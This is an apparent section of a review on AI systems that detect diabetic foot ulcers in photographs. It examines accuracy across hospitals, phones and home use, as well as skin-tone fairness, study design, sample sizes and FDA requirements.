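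Cassidy and colleagues used all their dark-skinned pictures for testing, so they couldn't measure how much training on such pictures would help. Researchers could make a first attempt with the existing 342 outlined pictures. They could remove duplicates, divide the pictures by patient where records allow, and train the same network with 0, 50, 100 and 200 of them, testing each time on the ones left out. Testing on a matched set of light-skinned pictures would show whether the additions reduced accuracy on light skin. If the score on dark skin were still rising at 200, collecting more photographs would probably help more than changing the network again.

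## Does accuracy hold in another hospital, on another phone or at home?

Accuracy often falls when a system is tested on photographs from somewhere new. In the clearest test between hospitals, the Dice scores of networks that outline ulcers fell by a third or more. There is much less evidence on detection. The main test took place in two English hospitals, one of which had supplied the training photographs. None of the studies described here measured accuracy on photographs that patients took at home.

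### What changes from one setting to another

Domain shift is a difference between the photographs used to train a system and those it analyses in use. The first column of the table describes the Lancashire photographs used to train many detectors. The second describes a phone test in two English hospitals (Cassidy, Yap and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of diabetic foot ulcers*). The third describes homes in Lima, Peru, where people photographed feet for a research project (Rebull, Almeida-Huanca and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Interactions Shaping the Use of a Mobile Health Intervention*).

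| | Lancashire photographs | English phone test | Homes in Lima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Three digital cameras | Two cheap Android models | The family's own phone |
| Light | Room light, no flash | Hospital light, no flash | Lamps, or the brightest room |
| Angle | Parallel to the wound, 30 to 40 cm away | Heel at the bottom, toes at the top | Whatever the patient could manage |
| Wound | Often after debridement | Before or after debridement | Not prepared by a clinician |
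| Feet without an ulcer | None in the detection training set | 41 of 203 photographs | Probably most |
| Photographer | Medical photographer | Foot specialist | Patient, relative or, in one case, a security guard |

If a patient holds the phone twice as far away as the clinic's photographer did, the ulcer covers a quarter as many pixels, and detectors do worst on small ulcers. A round ulcer seen from 60° to one side looks half as wide as it is. Kairys and colleagues note that most public wound collections used a constant distance, ordinary lighting and a perpendicular view, so networks that use them are trained on few pictures with unusual distances, angles or lighting. By contrast, Cassidy and colleagues say in their 2022 paper on the cloud system that their training photographs varied widely in distance, orientation and lighting.

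Debridement, in which a clinician cuts away callus and dead tissue, leaves a clean, red opening with a sharp edge. Before that, the same ulcer may have looked like a dark spot in thick skin, which is what a patient at home would photograph.

Specialist clinics also differ from one another. *Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Foot Ulcer Segmentation Through Mixing Self-Trained Weak Labels* (Hresko, Drotar and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of photographs from Melbourne that excluded ulcers on the heel or the top of the foot, ischaemic ulcers and ulcers after amputation. Staff took the photographs after washing and debriding the wound. A test using only these photographs would include few of the difficult cases that another clinic sees every week.

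Clinics may not agree on what counts as an ulcer. The Milwaukee annotators marked healing and dead tissue as wound, while the written instructions for DFUC2022 also include the damaged skin around the wound. If a network learns one rule and researchers score it by the other, its score falls even when it finds every wound.

### The 2020–21 test in two English hospitals

Between September 2020 and January 2021, foot specialists at Salford Royal and Lancashire Teaching Hospitals took 203 photographs of the feet of 81 adults with diabetes during ordinary appointments. Of these photographs, 162 showed at least one ulcer. Each specialist had a Nokia 1 Plus or a Motorola E5 Play, and the researchers set the phones to different low resolutions to make the task harder. The phones sent each picture to a server running a Faster R-CNN detector, which Goyal and colleagues had trained on Lancashire photographs.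 The detector drew a box around anything it scored as an ulcer.

Two podiatrists who had not taken part then looked at all 203 photographs with the detector's boxes already drawn. For each photograph, they counted the ulcers, the boxes they agreed with, the boxes they disagreed with and the ulcers without a box. The table shows their totals.

| | Podiatrist 1 | Podiatrist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes accepted | 189 | 155 |
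| Boxes rejected | 5 | 6 |
| Ulcers without a box | 19 | 13 |
| Photographs without an ulcer | 41 | 44 |
| Sensitivity | 0.909 | 0.923 |
| Specificity | 0.891 | 0.880 |

The published sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.89 are averages. One of the study's strengths is that the feet came from a working clinic and included 25 cases with an amputation and 55 with callus. Cassidy and colleagues also show the detector correctly ignoring bruising on one foot and newly healed skin on another, and finding some very small ulcers.

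The phone detector's sensitivity of 0.92 is higher than the 0.77 of the best detector in the 2020 challenge, probably because its test was more lenient rather than because it is a better detector. The podiatrists could accept any box that seemed to mark the ulcer, and the challenge detector reaches 0.90 under a looser overlap rule.

### Reasons to doubt the two figures

The visible boxes are the most serious problem. A podiatrist who sees a box around a reddish patch is more likely to accept it as an ulcer, and a picture with one box may seem finished, so a second, unmarked ulcer is easier to overlook. Podiatrist 1 noticed 19 ulcers that had no box. If another 19 went unnoticed, sensitivity would be 189 / 227, or 83%.

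The study had a better reference standard available. Before taking each picture, the treating specialist looked at the foot itself, without any boxes, and entered the number of visible ulcers into the app. The published sensitivity and specificity are instead based on what the two podiatrists could see in a photograph, so an ulcer hidden between the toes or outside the frame could not count as a miss.

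The podiatrists' totals also don't match. Both saw the same boxes, but one accepted or rejected 194 and the other 161. They also counted different numbers of ulcers, 208 and 168. The study reports high agreement between them (Krippendorff's alpha from 0.83 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect) but doesn't explain the 33-box difference. One podiatrist may have treated several boxes on the same wound as one.

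The specificity calculation mixes photographs with boxes. Podiatrist 1's figure is 41 / (41 + 5), where 41 is the number of ulcer-free photographs and 5 is the number of rejected boxes. Some of the rejected boxes were on feet that also had an ulcer, such as one around a toenail next to a wound. If all five were on such feet, no ulcer-free photograph had a false alarm and the specificity per photograph was 100%. If each was on a different ulcer-free photograph, it was 36 / 41, or 88%.

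A result of 41 out of 46 is compatible with a true specificity of anywhere from about 77% to 95%. The range should be wider, because the study has about 2.5 photographs per patient and pictures of the same patient are not independent. The researchers also report a higher specificity, 0.92, after merging overlapping boxes. To calculate it, they assumed that the podiatrists had rejected two of the five overlapping boxes and subtracted two false alarms, without asking anyone to judge the pictures again.

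**Another hospital.** All 1,775 training photographs came from the Lancashire trust, which was also one of the two test sites. The training and test photographs from Lancashire therefore showed the same clinic's rooms and possibly some of the same patients' feet. The other test site, Salford, supplied no training photographs, so a separate result for it would have been an external validation, but the paper gives only combined results.

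**Other phones.** The results show that a detector trained on pictures from proper cameras can work with cheap phones when specialists take the photos. Cassidy and colleagues present the study as evidence that phone quality makes no difference, but to show that, they would have had to photograph the same feet with a better camera and compare the results.

The participants were mostly white, and the only non-white patient's foot the paper describes had no open ulcer, which the detector correctly left unmarked. The study therefore provides no evidence of the detector's sensitivity on dark skin. The specialists recorded only six cases with ischaemia, although most ulcers are ischaemic or mixed. Such ulcers may be harder to find than the red wounds that probably made up most of this test.

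In the questionnaire that Cassidy and colleagues report, six specialist clinicians who had used the app gave it 6.5 out of 7 for ease of use and said its boxes were generally accurate when it found an ulcer. But they also commented on false alarms around callus and around areas where blood or fluid had leaked from a wound, though one argued that an alarm for leaked blood would at least bring the patient to the clinic. The two podiatrists, by contrast, rejected only five or six boxes in 203 photographs. Perhaps they accepted some boxes that a clinician examining the foot itself would have recognised as callus.

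### Tests with photographs from Bangladesh and India

Several newer studies use photographs from more than one country, but this doesn't always make them tests of domain shift. In *DFU_DIALNet*, Mahmud, Reza and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that labels small images as "ulcer" or "normal". Their main dataset combines DFUC2021 patches with 500 phone photographs from Bangladesh. Half of the phone photographs show ulcers, from private hospitals in Dhaka and Chittagong, and half show volunteers' healthy feet. They report an accuracy of 99.33% on this combined dataset, 95.61% on a public Kaggle dataset and 99.54% on DFUC2020, and conclude that the system generalises.

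These are probably three internal tests. The paper lists a separate training set and training accuracy for each collection, so the team apparently retrained the classifier each time. The difference between 99.33% and 95.61% therefore shows that one collection is harder than another, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the system loses in a new place.

The classifier got 841 of the 850 images in the main test right, or 98.9%. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. The paper lists 1,500 normal training images for DFUC2020, but every training photograph in that collection contains an ulcer, so the normal images must be crops or come from elsewhere.

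The team mixed the 500 new Bangladeshi photographs into the main dataset and reports no separate score for them. Training the classifier on Lancashire feet and then measuring its accuracy on the Bangladeshi photographs would have been a true external test.

*DFUCare* was tested in another country. Sendilraj, Pilcher and colleagues (2024) trained its detector, a small YOLOv5 model, on the public half of DFUC2020. On 200 photographs from the same collection, it had an F1 score of 0.78 and an mAP of 0.847. Removing the background by its colour raised the scores to 0.80 and 0.861.

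The researchers then tried the system at a foot clinic in Chandigarh, India, on 10 patients with 12 wounds, using an iPhone X. It drew a box on every wound, and two boxes on one of them. This is encouraging, but with so few wounds the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 74%. The pilot apparently included no healthy feet, so it couldn't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm. The paper also gives no F1 score or mAP for Chandigarh, so the results can't be compared with the internal figures on those measures.

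The photographs were also easier for the software to assess than a patient's snapshot would be. Staff placed a small printed marker beside each wound to let the software calculate its size, so someone had already found the wound and pointed the camera at it.

DFUCare also labels wounds as infected or ischaemic. In Chandigarh it made one mistake on ischaemia and none on infection across 12 wounds. Its accuracy on infection was only 80% in the internal test, but a system with that accuracy would get 12 in a row right about 7% of the time, so the pilot doesn't show that it improved in the new setting. The reference standard for these labels was better than in most studies, because the physician used wound cultures, pulses and blood-flow measurements rather than the photograph alone. Sendilraj and colleagues plan a further test at a hospital in Atlanta to see whether the system works on all skin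 tones.

A second dataset does not provide external validation if it comes from the same place as the first. *Incremental value of a cross-dataset ulcer-region prior for infection and ischaemia classification* (2026) combines DFUC2021 and DFUC2022, both from Lancashire, and describes all of its tests as internal.

### Trained in Milwaukee, tested in Lancashire

The best evidence on accuracy across hospitals comes from segmentation, because Milwaukee and Lancashire have both published photographs with the ulcers outlined. Benfatah trained three networks on the Milwaukee photographs and tested them, without further training, on 2,000 DFUC2022 photographs and the 160 Medetec images. The table shows the Dice scores.

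| Network | Milwaukee (internal) | Lancashire | Medetec |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B2 (transformer) | 0.834 | 0.557 | 0.786 |
| U-Net (convolutional) | 0.817 | 0.501 | 0.737 |
| DeepLabV3+ (convolutional) | 0.802 | 0.489 | 0.730 |

All three networks' Dice scores fell by about 0.3 on the Lancashire photographs, partly because those photographs are harder for any network. When Hresko and colleagues trained and tested a network within a single collection, it scored 0.859 on the Milwaukee photographs but only 0.711 on the Lancashire ones. By that measure, harder photographs account for about 0.15 of SegFormer's loss of 0.277, and training elsewhere accounts for about 0.13. This split is rough because the two studies used different networks and settings.

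Benfatah's networks did well on large, high-contrast wounds in the middle of the picture but failed completely when the wound was small, the light was poor, or something hid the wound's edge. Most ulcers in the Lancashire photographs cover less than 5% of the picture, and Benfatah shrank every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, so an ulcer covering 2% became about 36 pixels across. Some of the loss of accuracy may therefore come from the distance between the camera and the foot, which would also be a problem at home.

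The much smaller loss on Medetec is difficult to interpret, because most of those 160 images show other kinds of wound.

The transformer's score fell the least in Lancashire and hardly varied between training runs. Benfatah concludes that the type of network determines how well a system transfers between hospitals. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one transformer and two convolutional networks, especially as their training settings also differed. On Medetec, the transformer had the highest average score but slightly more failures than the other two (14, against 11 and 13).

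Other studies support the finding that scores are unreliable outside the training collection. For example, *Can deep learning wound segmentation algorithms developed for a dataset be effective* compares seven networks on the same two sources and reports large differences in performance when the training and test sets differ.

A small drop in accuracy can be a sign that the test was not really external. Asare and colleagues report a Dice score of 0.804 on their own test images and 0.746 on AZH. AZH shares many pictures with FUSeg, the source of their training images, although they describe AZH as an entirely separate clinical cohort. On eight Medetec images, the score was 0.52, and the network found only 38% of the wound pixels. The team revised the paper to withdraw an earlier claim that the network transfers robustly to new settings.

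Hresko and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of accuracy without asking anyone to outline wounds at the new hospital. They trained a network on one collection and used it to guess outlines for the other. They then blended pairs of photographs and outlines from the two collections and retrained the network on the blends, which should make it less sensitive to mistakes in its guesses.

Their abstract gives Dice scores of 0.714 with Lancashire as the new hospital and 0.561 with Milwaukee. The first score is surprising because it would mean that a network given expert outlines only from Milwaukee did as well in Lancashire as one trained there. The abstract may have swapped the two names. If so, the network lost about 0.15 in each direction, and its Lancashire score would almost match that of Benfatah's transformer. Either way, a large loss remained in at least one direction.

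None of these scores can be converted into a sensitivity for detection. An outline with a Dice score of 0.35 may still be in the right place, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the model missed the ulcer.

### Photographs taken at home

The Peruvian Foot Selfie project is collecting photographs that could show whether accuracy holds at home. Its team recruited 1,000 adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes in hospitals and invited up to 200 of them to continue taking pictures at home. It now has 12,164 images. The project aims to train a system to recognise healthy skin and six kinds of lesion, including cracks, callus, redness and ulcers, so it covers both early warning and ulcer detection.

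Rebull and colleagues report no accuracy results in their November 2026 paper. At the stage they describe, the app took and uploaded pictures but gave no diagnosis. They also don't say how many of the 12,164 images came from homes rather than hospitals.

It does describe in detail how people take such pictures. The researchers interviewed 14 people with diabetes and 10 caregivers after a month of home use. Some patients couldn't reach or see the sole of their foot. Others propped the foot on pillows, used a selfie stick or moved a lamp. One man said his foot came out crooked at first and sometimes reflected the light. One woman chose from about ten pictures her husband took. The app sometimes froze, and older phones could not always run it.

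These problems can also prevent a patient from taking the photograph at all, and accuracy scores don't include ulcers missed this way. Suppose a detector finds 92% of the ulcers in the photographs it receives, but patients manage to photograph only 60% of the feet that have one. The system then finds about 55% of all ulcers. People with poor sight or limited movement are likely to be missing from the photographs most often, and they also find it hardest to inspect their own feet.

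Caregivers took over much of the work, and all ten of those interviewed were women, mostly under 30. They sometimes skipped the task because they were tired or got home late. Clinicians in the earlier English test had also warned that older patients might need help with the app. Accuracy at home may therefore depend partly on who lives with the patient.

Another earlier system, described in the overview by Yap and colleagues, put the phone in one holder and the foot in another. This removes most of the variation in distance and angle, but the patient needs the equipment.

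Some participants in Lima believed that doctors were reviewing their pictures, although the consent forms didn't say so. The research team contacted people if it noticed a worrying lesion, and nurses sometimes followed up when participants stopped using the app, which may have encouraged the belief. A patient who thinks a doctor has seen the photograph may assume that hearing nothing means the foot is fine. The team plans to state in future versions that the feedback comes from AI.

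Alarms would also be wrong more often where more feet are healthy. In the English test, about 80% of the photographs showed an ulcer, and more than 96% of the boxes the system drew were right. If its sensitivity and specificity were the same at home, in a group of 1,000 people of whom 20 had an ulcer, it would find about 18 of the ulcers and raise about 108 false alarms. Only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

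### How well clinicians judge a phone photograph

As a safeguard, a clinician could check every photograph that triggers an alarm. Van Netten, Clark and colleagues (2017) tested how reliable assessments from photographs are in *The validity and reliability of remote diabetic foot ulcer assessment*, a study of 50 patients with foot ulcers in Brisbane, Australia. An experienced podiatrist examined each ulcer in person. Research assistants with an hour's training then took four pictures with an iPhone 4: a close-up, a wider view, the whole foot and the opposite side of the foot. Five other podiatrists answered the same questions as the first, using the pictures and some background information, and did so again at least two weeks later.

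The table shows how often they agreed on some of the questions. On a yes-or-no question, two people guessing at random would agree half the time.

| Question | Agreement between podiatrists | Agreement with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there ischaemia? | 54% | 74% |
| Is the wound infected? | 58% | 73% |
| Is treatment urgent? | 60% | 74% |
| Is there redness or spreading skin infection? | 68% | 77% |
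| Does the skin around the wound need debridement? | 86% | 93% |

Agreement with the in-person examination was also poor. Sensitivity ranged from 32% to 97% across the questions and specificity from 20% to 87%, and no question scored above 80% on both. The podiatrist who examined the patients judged that 44% of the ulcers needed treatment the same or next day, while the five podiatrists who assessed the photographs gave figures from 0% to 66%.

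The study also reports likelihood ratios, which show how much an answer should change the odds that a sign is present. The positive ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate (1 − specificity), and the highest for any question was 4.2. Of the 50 ulcers, 18% were infected (odds of 0.22). Even if a "yes" to the infection question had that highest ratio, it would raise the odds only to 0.92, a probability of 48%, which would leave the clinician unsure.

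Experience made little difference, since a newly qualified podiatrist with no experience of diabetic feet scored about as well as a specialist with 13 years' experience. Newer phones take better pictures than an iPhone 4, but van Netten and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because earlier studies with more advanced cameras had similar results.

The study did not test ulcer detection, because every patient had an ulcer. The researchers cite earlier work in which clinicians accurately identified ulcers and callus from pictures taken with specialised imaging devices. This work gives some support for having podiatrists judge the photographs in the English phone test. It gives weaker support for systems that also grade infection or blood supply, whose developers often rely on labels that experts assigned from photographs.

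Photographs can still be useful as part of a wider service. Van Netten and colleagues describe a trial in which patients had two of every three check-ups at home, with images sent to an expert clinic, and did about as well as patients who had all three at the clinic. In a second trial, in remote Australia, adding images and expert advice to standard care improved outcomes. In both trials, trained nurses were with the patients and could discuss the wound with specialists. A patient alone at home with a detector would have nobody to examine the foot when the picture was unclear.

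## What evidence is needed before clinical use?

Before clinics or patients rely on a foot ulcer detector, its developers should test it at hospitals that supplied none of its training photographs and compare its results with in-person examinations. They should decide beforehand how to report its accuracy for each skin tone. A trial should show whether the detector improves care, and monitoring should continue after release. None of the detectors described so far has completed all of these steps.

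### How often an alarm is right

The English phone test had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.89, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an ulcer by 0.92 / (1 − 0.89), or about 8.4.

If 80% of the feet have an ulcer, as in that test's photographs, an alarm raises the odds of an ulcer from 4 to about 33, so 97% of alarms are right. If 2% of the feet have an ulcer, an alarm raises the odds from about 0.02 to 0.17, so only 15% of alarms are right. The table assumes the same sensitivity and specificity throughout.

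| Share of feet with an ulcer | Alarms that are right | All-clears that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 26% |
| 10% | 48% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for people with diabetes in general. Zulfiqar and colleagues give a yearly incidence of 2%, so if an ulcer lasted six months on average, about 1 in 100 people would have one on any given day. The risk is much higher for people whose last ulcer has recently healed, so 10% may be closer for them.

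If 2% of people have an ulcer, the specificity would have to be about 98% for half of the alarms to be right. At a specificity of about 90%, someone with healthy feet who takes a photograph every week would get five or six false alarms a year if the errors were independent. But errors probably repeat for the same person, so someone with an ulcer-like callus might get an alarm nearly every week while others get none. A study of home use should therefore follow the same people over many photographs.

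### Testing at other hospitals

External validation is the cheapest step, because it can use photographs that other hospitals already have. The developer has to fix the software version and confidence threshold beforehand, since a threshold chosen after seeing the results will make the system look better than it is. Retraining at each new site, as Mahmud and colleagues apparently did, makes the validation a series of internal tests.

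Each hospital should supply photographs of consecutive patients, meaning everyone who attended in a given period. Picking only clear examples would leave out the blurred pictures and ambiguous wounds that occur in practice.

Studies should also report results separately for each hospital. Suppose a detector's sensitivity is 95%, 93%, 92% and 72% at four hospitals. The average is 88%, which doesn't match the result at any of them, and a fifth hospital would need to know why sensitivity was so much lower at the fourth.

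### Comparing the system with an examination of the foot

Existing photographs can't reveal an ulcer that was outside the frame or hidden between the toes. To count those misses, researchers need a prospective study, which recruits people before anyone knows whether they have an ulcer. It could work like this:

1. The clinic invites everyone with diabetes who is due for a foot check, whether or not they have a suspected wound.
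2. The person who would use the system in practice takes the photograph, on the phone they would normally use.
3. The software stores its result where neither the patient nor the examiner can see it.
4. A foot specialist who has not seen the photograph or the result examines the whole foot within a day and records the position of every ulcer.
5. Another specialist independently examines some of the feet, to show how often the two agree.
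6. The analysis counts an ulcer as missed if the photograph was unusable.

The English phone test fell short mainly on the third and fourth points, because its podiatrists judged photographs that the detector had already marked with boxes.

Examining only the people the detector flags saves money when few people have an ulcer, but it hides the ulcers the detector misses. Suppose 10,000 people take part and 200 have an ulcer. At the accuracy above, the detector correctly flags 184 of the 200 and raises 1,078 false alarms. If the clinic examines only these 1,262 people, it doesn't find the other 16 ulcers, and the sensitivity appears to be 100%.

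Examining a random tenth of the 8,738 people given an all-clear would help only a little, because it would find just one or two missed ulcers on average. The estimated sensitivity would still be 100% if it found none, and would be 82% if it found four.

A cheaper design would use the yearly foot examination that patients are already due. They could photograph their feet at home the evening before, and the examiner, with some training in recording every break in the skin, would provide the reference standard. This would also test the detector on home photographs.

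### Why an average can hide a failing group

Suppose a test set has 1,000 ulcers, 950 on light skin and 50 on dark skin. The detector finds 893 of the ulcers on light skin (94%) and 27 of those on dark skin (54%). Its overall sensitivity is 92% (920 of 1,000), even though it misses nearly half the ulcers on dark skin.

A small group has little effect on a detector's overall sensitivity. By the hand count, darker skin appears in 1.7% of the DFUC2022 photographs. If a detector found 92% of ulcers on light skin and none on dark skin, its overall sensitivity on a collection with that mix would still be about 90%.

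Separate accuracy figures for each skin tone can also mislead if the groups have different kinds of ulcer. Black and Hispanic adults in the US are more likely to have an advanced ulcer at diagnosis, and large ulcers are easier to detect. In the invented example below, 60% of ulcers on light skin are small, compared with 20% of those on dark skin.

| | Small ulcers found | Large ulcers found | All ulcers found |
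|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 85% | 95% | 89% |
| Dark skin | 75% | 90% | 87% |

The detector is clearly worse on dark skin for ulcers of either size, even though the overall gap is only two percentage points. It would do the most harm to people with new wounds, whom early detection is supposed to help. A study should therefore compare skin tones among ulcers of similar size as well as overall.

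### How many ulcers a comparison needs

A study needs enough ulcers in each skin tone group to detect a gap that matters. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.92 in one group and 0.82 in another. The usual formula for the number of ulcers per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.82 × 0.18) / (0.92 − 0.82)² ≈ 174

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a gap when none exists. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is its chance of detecting a real gap of this size. Products such as 0.92 × 0.08 measure how much random variation affects each group's result. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so smaller gaps need far more data. Detecting a fall from 0.92 to 0.87 would take about 590 ulcers in each group.

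These numbers apply only if every ulcer comes from a different person. If patients contribute several, the total must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, the factor used earlier for repeated photographs. If *m* is 2.5 ulcers per patient, matching the number of photographs per person in the English test, and *ρ* is 0.5, the factor is 1.75 and the study would need about 305 ulcers in each group instead of 174.

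Comparing false alarms between groups would need a separate sample of ulcer-free feet, with about 207 in each group to detect a fall in specificity from 0.89 to 0.79.

Showing that a detector works equally well on both groups takes even more data. If its sensitivity were 0.92 in both groups, a study would need about 460 ulcers per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of five percentage points.

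Finding 174 ulcers on dark skin by screening would require examining about 8,700 dark-skinned people if 2% had an ulcer. A specialist clinic where 5% of patients with ulcers had dark skin would need to recruit 3,480 patients with ulcers. A more practical study would recruit both dark-skinned and light-skinned patients at clinics that have many patients with dark skin.

Before they see any results, researchers should write down which patient groups they will compare, the smallest accuracy gap that matters and how they will analyze the data. If a team compares ten subgroups at the usual 5% level, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one false difference, assuming independent comparisons. A team that chooses its groups afterwards may also pick the ones that make its system look fairest. Staff should measure skin tone on the patient, because labels from photographs are unreliable.

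### Testing whether patients do better

An accurate detector may still not help anyone if, for example, clinics ignore its alarms or patients have already found the ulcers it detects. *Advances in the application of artificial intelligence-driven multi-modal imaging technologies* argues that developers should link each output to a clinical decision and to an outcome that matters to patients.

A reasonable first comparison is between clinicians who use the system and clinicians who don't. Researchers should also report the results by skin tone, since in a 2024 experiment by Groh and colleagues, suggestions from a system described as fair widened the gap in primary care doctors' accuracy across skin tones.

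A trial would then randomly assign patients or whole clinics to use the detector or continue with usual care. It would be better to measure an outcome across all participants, such as the share who develop a severe ulcer or need an amputation, than the share of ulcers that heal within 12 weeks. A detector could raise the healing share just by finding tiny wounds that would have healed anyway.

A trial of whether the detector prevents severe ulcers would need far fewer participants if it enrolled high-risk patients. If a quarter of new ulcers become severe and the detector prevents a quarter of the severe ones, a trial among all people with diabetes would need about 44,000 people in each arm, because only about 0.5% would have a severe ulcer within a year. Among people with a recently healed ulcer, 42% have another within a year, so about 10% would have a severe one and the trial would need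 about 2,000 people in each arm. Trials of home temperature monitoring have shown a benefit from early warning, so a trial with high-risk patients seems feasible.

*IntuitionLabs' FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide, cites a review of 691 AI devices cleared in the US. Randomised trial data were cited for only 1.6% of them, and patients' health outcomes were reported for fewer than 1%.

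### Monitoring after release

A detector can become less accurate after release because phones, patients or the software change. The simplest check is to track how often it raises an alarm. This would reveal a surge in false alarms after a camera update, but a rise in missed ulcers would barely change the alarm rate. If sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.82 in the 10,000 people above, the number of alarms would drop only from 1,262 to 1,242.

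Complaints are not a reliable way to find missed ulcers, because a patient who can't feel the wound doesn't know that the software missed it. A more reliable method is for the service to look up a patient's most recent photographs whenever a specialist diagnoses a new ulcer, and check whether the detector had given an all-clear. If the clinic also recorded skin tone, it could compare misses between groups.

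The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a timetable for studies after a product is cleared in *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), an order on software that helps doctors assess skin lesions. The company should generally submit a study plan within 30 days of clearance. It should then enrol its first patient within six months of the plan's approval, half of the patients within two years and all of them within three.

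The FDA expects studies done after a product's release to help fill gaps in the evidence on groups with few patients in the original tests. But the product could then be on sale for more than three years before anyone knows how well it works for those groups. If a detector might miss ulcers on dark skin, it would be safer to get that evidence before release.

### What systematic reviews found

According to recent reviews, most research has not reached these steps. Zulfiqar and colleagues mapped 46 studies of AI for foot ulcers and found no prospective designs. External validation was rare and limited to studies of prediction and monitoring. Most studies used existing data from a single centre.

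The review's finding of no prospective studies is probably slightly too strong. It includes DFUCare, whose developers tried it on ten patients in Chandigarh, and the review's summary lists prospective patients among the data sources. The team couldn't get the full text of 41 of the 148 reports it looked for, and it didn't rate the studies' risk of bias. Still, a few small pilots would not change the overall conclusion.

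Alhasson and Alharbi rated risk of bias using QUADAS-2, a standard tool for studies of diagnostic accuracy. It covers how researchers chose the patients, how they ran the test, what reference standard they used, and whether all patients went through the same process. Alhasson and Alharbi rated most studies as low risk, although it was often unclear how researchers had chosen the patients.

This is more reassuring than it should be. None of the four areas directly covers leakage between the training and test sets. The review also reports conflicting counts, with 102 included studies in some places and 127 in others, and both 153 and 1,016 full texts examined.

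Reviewers also have to adapt QUADAS-2 to studies that have no patients in the usual sense. *Artificial Intelligence Methods for Diagnostic and Decision-Making Assistance in Chronic Wounds*, which applied the tool to 93 studies, judged the reference standard by the quality of the annotations, even when the annotations didn't come from a clinical setting. This way, a study with carefully labeled photographs could get a good rating for its reference standard even if nobody had examined the patients' feet in person.

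In *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification Models Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques*, Silva, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) were much more critical of studies on another task, predicting whether an ulcer will heal or lead to amputation or death. They rated all 11 included studies as high risk of bias, mainly because of inconsistent definitions, small samples and poor handling of missing data. The studies produced 55 models, often with no indication of which was best, and most studies didn't report 95% intervals for accuracy.

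The reviews used different tools and covered different kinds of study, so their contrasting verdicts don't show that detection research is better. A high-risk rating means that a model's published accuracy may be wrong, not that the model itself is.

External validation is scarce in other areas of medical imaging too. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* screened 318 records and excluded 211 because they had no external validation. Only six studies met all the criteria.

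### Reporting guidelines and diverse datasets

Reporting guidelines list what a paper should tell its readers. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant one for a foot ulcer detector, and it extends an older checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the additions cover where the data came from, how people labelled them, how the developers built the algorithm, external evaluation and fairness.

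Among other guidelines, TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, such as those that estimate whether an ulcer will heal, and DECIDE-AI covers early, small clinical studies. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to the standard checklist for trial plans, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 to the one for trial results. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, these items include the version of the algorithm, how people worked with it and an analysis of its errors.

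Following these guidelines would expose many of the problems in foot ulcer research. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on evaluating medical AI, notes that diagnostic studies often leave out how they chose the threshold, how accuracy varied between subgroups and how uncertain the results were. But reporting guidelines don't set a minimum standard that a study must meet, so a paper could follow STARD-AI closely and still report that its test set included no dark-skinned patients.

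According to *HTN's Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025), an international project called STANDING Together agreed on 29 recommendations about datasets through repeated rounds of expert opinion, a public consultation and interviews. Eighteen cover how to document a dataset, including a summary in plain language, and the rest cover how developers use datasets.

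The DFUC2022 form falls well short of the recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2025). The organisers could fix part of the problem without taking new photographs by publishing the number of patients, their ages and skin tone ratings from several people. The recommendations aim to make a dataset's limits visible but, like a reporting guideline, they can't add patients who are missing from the data.

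### What US device rules require

Two FDA orders from 2026 come closest to covering foot ulcer software. In May, the FDA (2026) authorised DeepView AI, which marks the parts of a burn unlikely to heal within 21 days. The order also created a class for software that helps healthcare providers assess skin wounds. The March order covers software that helps physicians trained in skin cancer assess suspicious lesions.

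Both orders require evidence that clinicians do better with the software than without it. Both also require the manufacturer to test the software on its own, justify the choice of reference standard and show that results are repeatable across operators. They differ on several points that matter for skin tone.

| | Wound assessment, May 2026 | Skin lesions, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup | By "relevant risk factors", with none named | By age, body site, skin phototype and other relevant factors |
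| Minimum sensitivity | None, but the manufacturer must justify the result | 90% for lesions most likely to spread, or a justified alternative |
| Study after release | Not among the special requirements | Required unless the FDA decides it is unnecessary |
| Label describes the patients used in training | Not required | Required |

Skin phototype here means the Fitzpatrick type, which the March order describes as an independent risk factor for skin cancer. That may be why the order names it. Burns and foot ulcers aren't linked to the sun in the same way, so a manufacturer of wound software might argue that skin tone isn't a "relevant risk factor". The FDA could still require results by skin tone, because the May order also requires the label to give results for all clinically relevant subgroups and to name those for whom the device may not work as expected.

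The stricter wording in the March order followed a public dispute. In July 2022, the FDA asked an expert panel about its plan to move these devices out of its strictest class. Most members thought there was too little information to set suitable requirements for them, and several wanted the devices to stay where they were. The panel advised that studies should include all skin phototypes, with some flexibility where skin cancer is rare. The FDA moved the devices anyway, but added the requirements on skin phototype and on studies after release.

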